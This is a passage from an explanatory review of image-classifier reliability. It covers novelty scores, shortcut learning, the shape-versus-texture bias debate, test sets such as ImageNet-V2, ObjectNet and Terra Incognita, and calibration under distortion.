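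Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The cats later behaved as if they could barely see lines in the other direction. A cat raised with vertical stripes would chase a rod held upright but ignore it when the experimenter turned it sideways. The comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that better processing of the available signals would not have helped the cat.

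Sivaprasad and Fritz looked for missing features by checking how much of an image the network's calculation takes into account. They used a B-cos network, whose calculation for a given image reduces to a single set of weights on that image. When the image contains patterns that the network uses, these weights resemble the image. Any part of the image that the weights don't match may be a novel feature. The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine between the weights and the image. They add it to an ordinary familiarity score, which is the distance from the image's features to those of the two nearest training images.

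They tested the combination on anomaly detection, where one class counts as normal and everything else is an anomaly. Accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 with dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, but stayed at 0.83 with trucks and pickup trucks. For comparisons like these, where the anomaly is a different kind of object rather than a small defect, they calculated novelty from the network's late layers instead of from the pixels. The combined score can therefore miss anything that the earlier layers fail to represent.

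Their main claim is that accounting for novel features reduces missed anomalies by up to 40%. That figure is uncertain, because they call the same errors false negatives in some places and false positives in others. The comparison also used the best possible threshold for each class, which requires knowing the right answers beforehand. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. A scratched bottle can have every familiar feature of a bottle, and a score based only on those features won't flag it as an anomaly.

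### Does closeness to the training images predict a correct label?

If confidence depends on learned features, a classifier should probably be most reliable on images close to its training images. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) tested this in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* with six classifiers trained on ImageNet. They measured closeness with a separate network, DINO-v2, rather than with the classifiers' own features or confidence. Other researchers had trained DINO-v2 on 142 million unlabeled images. It turned every ImageNet training image and every test image into a list of numbers, and Kazanskii and Kasianov trusted a classifier's label only if enough training images lay within a set distance of the test image.

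A stricter distance limit leaves fewer labels to trust, but these should be correct more often. The score used to summarise this trade-off is the average gain in accuracy over trusting every label, across limits that keep between 10% and 100% of the images, divided by the largest possible gain. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that every trusted label is correct.

The test images all belonged to known classes, so this was a test of covariate shift. One set was ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. The classifier DeiT-Base labelled 69.6% of these correctly, and its gain was 0.449, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 83% on the labels that passed. Closeness therefore helped predict which labels were right. However, the test favoured this measure, because Kazanskii and Kasianov had chosen the number of neighbours using other ImageNet-V2 images.

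The result also depends on which network measures closeness. Replacing DINO-v2 with MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet's own labels, reduced DeiT-Base's gain to 0.194. The paper attributes most of DINO-v2's advantage over its predecessor to its broader training images. So the experiment doesn't show that a classifier's own features, learned only from ImageNet, would be an equally good guide to its reliability.

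A score that predicts which labels are correct can still be poor at detecting that images come from a new source. Closeness helped identify the photographs that DeiT-Base labelled correctly, but its AUROC for telling ImageNet-V2 photographs from ImageNet ones was only 0.587.

The other test set, ObjectNet, contains images of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Detection was easier, with an AUROC of 0.851, but DeiT-Base labelled only 26.9% of the images correctly. The gain fell to 0.214 and varied widely between groups of classes. Average accuracy on the labels that passed was roughly 43%, so the classifier was more often wrong than right even on images close enough to the training images to pass.

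## Are these the features that define the class, or shortcuts?

A classifier's high score can come from learned patterns that are part of the object, such as a dog's muzzle, or from ones that only accompany it, such as a leash. Both raise the logit for "dog" in the same way, so we can't tell from the score which kind produced it, and the usual accuracy test doesn't show this either.

### Different rules can get the same test score

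*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with an artificial task in which a small network learned to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When position no longer matched the label, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

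A classifier can solve the training task with at least three rules, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules also pass an ID test. Researchers usually create such a test by randomly splitting one collection of images into training and test sets, so a pattern that predicts the label in one set predicts it in the other. If two rules give the same label to every picture that a source produces, neither testing on more pictures from that source nor checking calibration on them will distinguish the rules.

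Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. An overfitted rule, by contrast, works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source, so an ID test catches it. To catch a shortcut, someone has to suspect it and then build test images in which it no longer agrees with the label. For example, changing the sizes of the stars and moons would expose a classifier that counts white pixels but not one that goes by position.

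Classifiers also learn shortcuts outside artificial tasks. Geirhos and colleagues describe one that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and much of its accuracy came from pneumonia being more common in some hospitals than in others.

### The patterns are real, even when people can't see them

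The star and moon network used position, which did predict the label in its training pictures. Nothing in those pictures indicated that people would prefer it to use shape. Calling position a shortcut is a judgement about the task, and it depends on what people mean by "star".

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make a similar case for patterns that people can't make sense of. An adversarial example is an image with a small, calculated change that a person would hardly notice but that makes a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute these errors to patterns in the data that predict the label very well but are easy to disrupt, whereas earlier explanations treated the errors as faults in the network. They call these patterns *non-robust features* and report that they are widespread in standard datasets. They also built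 datasets in which only the non-robust features were informative, and classifiers trained on these datasets did well.

Later papers disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are useful in their own right. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that, in a network trained in the standard way, non-robust features typically respond to small patterns linked to larger ones that people can interpret. A unit might, for example, respond to a few pixels at the edge of a cat's ear, which would make it fragile but still related to the cat.

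If Ilyas and colleagues are right, high confidence based on such a pattern is reasonable for images from the same source. We can only find out whether the pattern defines the class by changing the images, which researchers have done in several ways.

### Changing the background

The background is the easiest suspected shortcut to test because it is clearly not part of the object. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

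*Noise or Signal* (2020) measured this kind of dependence with ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Classifiers could often label images that showed only the background. This proves that backgrounds contain usable information, but a classifier might still ignore that information when the object is visible. The paper therefore also pasted objects onto new backgrounds. In one set of images, the new background came from another picture of the same class. In the other, it came from a random class, so it provided no information about the right label. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy:

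$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}$$

A classifier that labels 90% of images correctly with same-class backgrounds and 78% with random ones has a gap of 12 percentage points. Both sets of images contain visible traces of cutting and pasting, so this comparison is fairer than one against the original photographs.

The gap still combines two effects. A random background removes helpful evidence and adds evidence for the wrong class. A fish pasted onto a road, for example, is no longer surrounded by water, and the road favours "vehicle". *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) includes control images that can help separate these effects by showing each object alone on plain black, plain white, or random noise with roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail found in natural photographs. It mainly finds that recognition declines steadily as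 the semantic distance between object and background grows, which suggests that less related backgrounds do more harm. Pasting artefacts alone wouldn't explain this trend if they are equally visible at every distance.

Some reliance on backgrounds is sensible. People also recognise objects faster in expected settings, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, though their accuracy falls much less than a classifier's when the setting is missing. Relying on the background becomes a problem when a classifier can label an image by its background despite a conflicting object, or can give a confident label when there is no object.

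### Confident labels from a few dozen pixels

Swapping backgrounds only tests a shortcut that someone has already thought of. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead searched each image for a small set of pixels that was enough to keep the classifier confident. The basic method starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces confidence least, until few pixels are left. On CIFAR-10, they kept 5% of each image, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels.

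The table gives their results for ResNet20, one of three networks they tested on CIFAR-10. "Selected" means that the search chose the pixels.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% |
| Whole | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Whole | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

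The network trained on whole images did just as well with 95% of the pixels removed, and its confidence rose by 0.035 on average. But four participants who labelled 100 of these reduced images got only 19.2% right, when guessing would give 10%. People score about 94% on whole CIFAR-10 images.

Carter and colleagues also tested Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. On average, only 9% of an image was enough for it to reach a confidence of 0.9, and those pixels were often near the borders. They were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and in the sky in one of a traffic light.

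These results prove that a classifier can be highly confident without anything a person would accept as evidence. When shown a whole image, it may still use the other pixels, because a set of pixels can be enough for a confident prediction without being all the classifier uses. The search also tries a very large number of combinations and keeps whatever works for one network. When Carter and colleagues gave the pixels selected using one ResNet18 to a second ResNet18, trained the same way, the second was 25.8% accurate, compared with 94.8% for the first.

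Carter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the pixels contain real patterns of the dataset, because new networks trained only on selected pixels did so well. Another possible explanation is that the new networks learned from the positions of those pixels. The search used the first network's prediction to decide which pixels to keep, so their positions may reveal that prediction. They ran the search on the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid adding information about the right answer. But for ResNet20 the two classes are the same in more than 92% of test images, so this only partly protects against the problem.

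The smallest sufficient sets were larger for images that a network labelled correctly than for images it got wrong, a finding that is harder to dismiss as a product of the search. The networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, so we would expect those images to need more pixels to reach a given confidence. Labels that rest on very little of the image therefore seem more likely to be wrong, even at the same level of confidence.

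### Cat-shaped, with the skin of an elephant

A table top is an obvious shortcut for recognising a pizza, as sky is for a traffic light. Texture is a harder case, because fur is part of a cat. But a classifier that recognises cats only by their fur would miss a cat in a line drawing, and it might label a fur coat as a cat. Shape and texture are both *cues*, visible properties of an object that can help identify it.

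*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known test of whether shape or texture matters more to a classifier. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters all over an image and were the standard design for image classifiers at the time. The researchers used style transfer to give the object in one photograph the texture of another, producing, for example, an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a confidence of 0.71. It labelled the altered image "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.64, and its top three classes for that image included no kind of cat.

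The full test had 1,280 such images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures in 16 broad categories. All the networks had labelled every source photograph correctly, so each cue was recognisable before the mixing. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then picked one of the 16 categories. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The result is a ratio known as *shape bias*:

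$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape's category and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture's.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The difference between people and networks is very large, but the ratio excludes the many answers that match neither category.

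The researchers suspected that the networks relied on texture because it was enough to classify ImageNet photographs. They tested a variant of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline. Its five highest-scoring classes included the right one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. On this set, Stylized-ImageNet, the patch-based network scored only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture can therefore rely mainly on either texture or shape, depending on its training images.

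### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the difference between people and networks. The transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more area than the shape. People in the experiment answered by clicking small icons of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

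Burgert and colleagues also distinguish *preference* from *reliance*. A conflict test measures preference, which is the cue a classifier follows when two cues disagree. Such disagreements almost never occur in ordinary photographs. A classifier might follow the texture in a conflict test and still recognise the object by its shape if the texture were missing. They measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much accuracy remained.

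They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks labelled the resulting images. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a transformer trained on images together with their captions.

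| | Shuffled, 9 pieces | Shuffled, 36 pieces | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
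| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and nearly three quarters when local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs mainly rely on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. A modern training recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the 36-piece images with the same architecture, and CLIP came very close to people on every measure. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

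The comparison between columns is weak. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. The two measures have different scales, so we can't say exactly how unequal the treatments were. But accuracy may have dropped more after shuffling because shuffling did more damage, not because shape mattered more to the network. Shuffling also creates new straight edges where the pieces meet. The comparison within a column is much safer, since people and networks were tested on the same images. It shows that the basic ResNet-50 does far worse than people when local shape is lost.

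### Matching the damage

In 2026, a direct reply tried to fix the mismatch. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, measured how much each treatment blurs the differences between categories. They described every image with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements, so that the result wouldn't depend on any of the networks under test. They then calculated $J$, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by a treatment is

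$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the SDI is 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with ordinary blur and disrupted shape by warping the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more of their accuracy under blur than under warping. This supports the view that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

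The reply also changed the treatment, so matching the damage may not be what reversed the result. Warping bends an image's outlines but leaves them connected, while shuffling cuts them apart, so warping should disrupt a network that relies on short pieces of outline much less. Blur isn't a clean treatment either, because it softens outlines as well as surfaces. On one of the edge measures that Jiang and colleagues borrowed from Burgert and colleagues, the blurred images scored only 0.567, where 1 means no change. The SDI also depends on the handcrafted measurements, which may not capture the damage that affects a network.

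Even so, the reply considerably weakens the case for local shape. If a different way of disrupting shape can reverse the order, then the size of a drop in accuracy depends as much on how the images were altered as on the network.

### Is the architecture to blame?

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, defends the original claim and argues further that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data won't remove it. Small filters favour local detail, and later layers discard much of the information about where each detail was. Kayyam also objects that the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues have texture in the background, and that the suppression method of Burgert and colleagues only partly removes each cue.

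Kayyam's own experiment used tiny artificial images of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots. Either shape or texture was enough to solve the training task, and size and position varied at random. Networks trained on these images were nearly perfect when shape and texture agreed. In the conflict test, Kayyam swapped the textures so that squares had dots and circles had stripes, and the predictions followed the texture. The suppression test also showed a preference for texture, since the networks did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

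The experiment is clean, but it gives only limited support to the claim about architecture. Kayyam included a vision transformer and a plain network with no convolutions, and reports that texture alone consistently beat shape alone. If networks without small filters have the same preference, those filters can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps stripes and dots were easier to learn than the difference between a square and a circle in an image 28 pixels wide. The texture-only images were also textured from edge to edge, to avoid revealing a shape, so they contained more texture than the training images.

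Results on real photographs also suggest that the preference depends on training. Besides the ResNet-50 that reached 81% after training on repainted images, Jiang and colleagues cite *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which found that training data and the random changes applied to training images can substantially alter the measured preference. Kayyam argues, however, that such training changes the network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change again. This prediction can be tested, but the toy experiment didn't test it.

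The conference paper *Position* makes a more persuasive argument in its abstract that evidence for shape bias usually reflects sensitivity to fragments of outline and not to the arrangement of the whole object. This is close to Burgert and colleagues' finding that CNNs depend on *local* shape. Much of the dispute is then about whether a short piece of contour counts as shape or as texture. Both sides can accept that ordinary CNNs trained on ImageNet rely heavily on small-scale patterns. These patterns may well belong to the object, but they don't define it, since patches of fur and the curve of an ear aren't enough to make an animal a cat.

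### Does a preference for shape make a classifier more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images beat the ordinary one on almost every kind of distortion they tried, including noise and changes in contrast, but not on blur. Its accuracy on normal photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised it to 76.7%. They credited the improvements to the network's greater use of shape.

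Repainting changes the network's preference for shape, but it also exposes the network to a huge variety of unusual images, which alone could make it more robust. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 classifiers to find out whether shape bias goes with robustness more generally. All were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, so they differed only in training method. The largest distinct group came from *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool the network as training examples.

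The table shows the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy on four kinds of test. A value of 1 means accuracy always rises with shape bias, and −1 means it always falls as shape bias rises. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant. The figures come from the conference poster by Gavrikov and Keuper.

| Test images | All 48 networks | Adversarially trained | Others |
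|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Corrupted or unusually hard photographs | −0.53 | −0.91 | – |
| Drawings, sketches and stylised images | – | – | 0.41 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.47 | – | – |

The last three rows are not positive throughout, as they would be if shape bias made classifiers robust in general. Networks with more shape bias did worse on corrupted photographs when the comparison included adversarially trained networks, and there was no significant relationship without them. The only encouraging figure for the other networks is the 0.41 for drawings and stylised images, which lack the usual textures and leave a classifier only shape to use.

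The positive correlation for adversarial examples is probably misleading. It appears across all 48 networks but in neither group separately. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to adversarial examples and also tends to raise its shape bias, so mixing the two groups is enough to produce a correlation even if shape bias contributes nothing to resistance. The −0.98 correlation is also hard to interpret, because the adversarially trained networks differed mainly in the strength of the attack used in training. Stronger attacks could have raised shape bias and lowered accuracy independently.

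#### The measure may be at fault

A weak correlation could also mean that shape bias is a poor measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network whose answers match the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures. If its answers still match the shape 20% of the time but match the texture 5% of the time instead of 30%, its shape bias doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

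The cue-conflict images make this worse, because networks often recognise neither cue. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all of ImageNet's labels instead of just the test's categories, on average 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. People had trouble too, and their agreement about the textures was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image shows only the relevant cue, and the score depends on how high the right label ranks among all the network's labels. A standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference on this test. Its texture share was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training didn't significantly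 change the preference, although it had produced a large shift towards shape on the cue-conflict test. This casts doubt on the shape bias in the adversarially trained column of the table above, which may reflect lost sensitivity to texture.

Kim and colleagues scored shape and texture separately and found that ResNet-50 networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at using both. But ImageNet accuracy measures in-distribution performance, so this finding doesn't establish anything about robustness. REFINED-BIAS also never puts the two cues in conflict, and the researchers judged it partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method.

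The suppression experiments suggest that a single preference score predicts so little because a ratio of shape answers to texture answers doesn't measure how well a network can use the remaining cues when one is missing. When Burgert and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's basic training with a modern recipe, the network kept more of its accuracy after every treatment, whether it weakened shape, texture or colour. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than CNNs under both blur and warping. These networks had not simply exchanged one cue for another.

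## Does confidence stay reliable when known classes look different?

Under covariate shift, the right label is still on the classifier's list, so we can check whether the classifier picks it and whether its confidence falls when it doesn't. Confidence can fall and still be much too high, so a drop alone doesn't show that it is reliable.

Suppose a classifier always outputs a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.70. An engineer tests it on 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 photographs of the same classes taken in fog.

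| Confidence | Ordinary photographs | Labelled correctly | Photographs in fog | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 760 (95%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the ordinary photographs, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90%. In fog, its mean confidence falls by 7.5 points to 0.825, while its accuracy falls by 30 points to 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.225. Someone who acts only on labels with a confidence of 0.95 is wrong 5% of the time on the ordinary photographs and 20% of the time in fog.

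Confidence separates right labels from wrong ones about as well in fog as on ordinary photographs. The probability that a random correct label has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is 0.71 in fog and 0.72 on the ordinary photographs. So a classifier's confidence can still rank its labels usefully after it has stopped matching the classifier's accuracy.

### Three tests that keep the classes and change the images

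Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the steps that produced the first (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in random positions around their homes (*ObjectNet*, 2019). Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested classifiers on photos from camera traps (fixed cameras that animals set off) at sites absent from training (*Recognition in Terra Incognita*, 2018).

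| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second ImageNet test set (ImageNet-V2) | The photographs and, unintentionally, their difficulty | Classes, source of the images, labelling procedure | ResNet-152 falls from 78.3% to 67.0% |
| ObjectNet | Room, rotation and viewpoint, along with the people taking the photographs | The 113 classes it shares with ImageNet | Six networks fall by 40 to 45 points |
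| Terra Incognita | Camera site, and with it background, lighting and viewing angle | Region, species and, roughly, how common each one is | Inception v3 falls from 80.9% to 59.0% |

#### A second ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set without trying to make it harder than the first. They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, with a similar range of upload dates. Paid annotators saw grids of 48 candidates and picked the ones that showed a given class. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of annotators who pick it, and the researchers chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

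Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set. Chance can't explain this, because the random error on 10,000 images is only about one point. Researchers had used the old test images for almost a decade to choose between designs, so the networks might have overfit to them. In that case, the latest networks should have gained little on new images. But each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy on new images by the same amount.

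Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They supported this with two easier versions of the new test set. The matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the old set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the old set for the easier version with an average of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher for the one with an average of 0.93.

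In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason why the matching had gone wrong. Only about ten annotators had judged each image, so some photographs got a high selection frequency by luck. This was more common among the raw Flickr candidates than among ImageNet's photographs, which had already been filtered once. The new images were therefore harder to recognise, on average, than ImageNet images with the same measured frequency. When 40 annotators judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet's photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

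The correction weakens the claim that classifiers fail on new photographs that are just like the old ones. It matters less for whether their confidence is reliable, because the new images have correct labels and most people recognise them. A classifier that gets more of these images wrong should also be less confident about them.

#### Objects in odd positions

Workers took the photos for ObjectNet on their phones, lining up each object with a box on the screen. Each photo was randomly assigned one of 50 rotations, three viewpoints and four rooms, so that none of these could predict the class. The final set has 50,000 images in 313 classes. ResNet-152 labelled 29% of the images in the 113 shared classes correctly, while seven people recognised about 95% of the objects in a preliminary test.

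Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the three controls. For each class, they ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all classes. The top-ranked room was 15 points ahead of the bottom one, and the same method gave gaps of 15 points for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. But ranking produces a gap even when the room makes no difference. Each class has about 160 images, or 40 per room. If a classifier were right 29% of the time in every room and class, chance alone would put the top-ranked room about 15 points ahead of the bottom one. The chance gap would be somewhat smaller for real classes, which differ in accuracy, but the gap for rooms is still weak evidence that rooms matter.

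A retraining experiment is better evidence that ObjectNet is difficult for reasons beyond its unfamiliar style of photograph. Barbu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152's last layer on some of the ObjectNet images. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, and to only 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. Retraining the last layer doesn't change the features it uses, so those features probably don't separate ObjectNet's objects well.

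*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the classifiers should have been given only the part of each picture containing the object, not whole scenes, which often had several objects in them. Some of the drop could then come from labelling the wrong object. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) avoids this problem by showing the same object upright and rotated, with no background. People were nearly 100% accurate, and the best network trained only on images scored 82%. Most models that combine vision and language also did much worse than people, but Google's Gemini did not. The test has just 147 images, and the researchers deliberately included rotations that one network, EfficientNet, had got wrong.

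The ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 scores above come from networks designed in 2018 or earlier. In Kazanskii and Kasianov's tests, the newer DeiT-Base labelled only about a quarter of ObjectNet's images correctly, so a newer design trained on ImageNet doesn't necessarily close the gap. Gemini's result suggests much broader training can help, at least with rotation.

#### Animals at new camera sites

Beery and colleagues picked 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They trained Inception v3 on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten sites on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other sites. Alternating the days kept the seasons the same in training and testing. The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones.

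They repeated the experiment with each picture cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background. The error rates fell to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. The gap between them shrank from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, but the error rate at new sites went from 115% higher than at familiar sites to 140% higher. The surroundings therefore seem to account for part of the problem, and lighting, viewing angle and the background left in the crop could explain the rest. *WildIng* (2026) combines these American camera-trap pictures with others from African savanna to study an even larger change of place.

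Terra Incognita also has a little evidence about confidence. The cameras take short bursts of pictures, and Beery and colleagues counted how often the most confident prediction in a burst was right and how often at least one prediction was right. Among bursts with at least one correct prediction, the most confident prediction was wrong in 3.3% at familiar sites and 8.2% at new sites. Bursts with both right and wrong predictions were probably more common at new sites, which would raise the figure there even if confidence were an equally good guide to which prediction was right. Finding out more requires measuring calibration directly.

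### Calibration gets worse as images change more

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each. They compared ordinary confidence with several ways of improving it, including temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles. For temperature scaling, they fitted the constant on undistorted images. Dropout switches off random units and averages the probabilities over many runs. An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.

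The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over all the altered versions; the worst quarter have an ECE above the upper quartile.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
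| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew stronger. Temperature scaling helped, but ECE still rose sharply under strong distortion. For example, the invented classifier is already perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs, so a constant fitted to them would be 1 and wouldn't change its confidence in fog. To find a better constant, the engineer would need labelled photographs taken in fog.

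Ensembles did best under strong distortion. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "dog" 0.9, the average for each is at most 0.5, so disagreement lowers confidence without anyone having to predict how the images will change. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the benefit of ensembles didn't simply come from having more units. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though running five takes five times as much computation as running one.

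Ovadia and colleagues tested a 20-layer and a 50-layer ResNet, but confidence stays more reliable in newer designs when images are distorted. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 classifiers from 16 families. As distortion increased, calibration worsened more slowly in vision transformers and in MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, than in the other families. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones.

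The two papers made different comparisons, which may explain why they appear to disagree about whether good calibration on familiar images carries over to changed ones. Ovadia and colleagues mostly kept the network design fixed and varied the correction, and they found that good calibration usually doesn't carry over. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared network families and found that those with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also the best on ImageNet-V2, on drawings and sculptures of ImageNet classes, and on photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had mislabelled them. A correction can fit familiar images without improving the features, whereas a better design may improve the features for both kinds of image.

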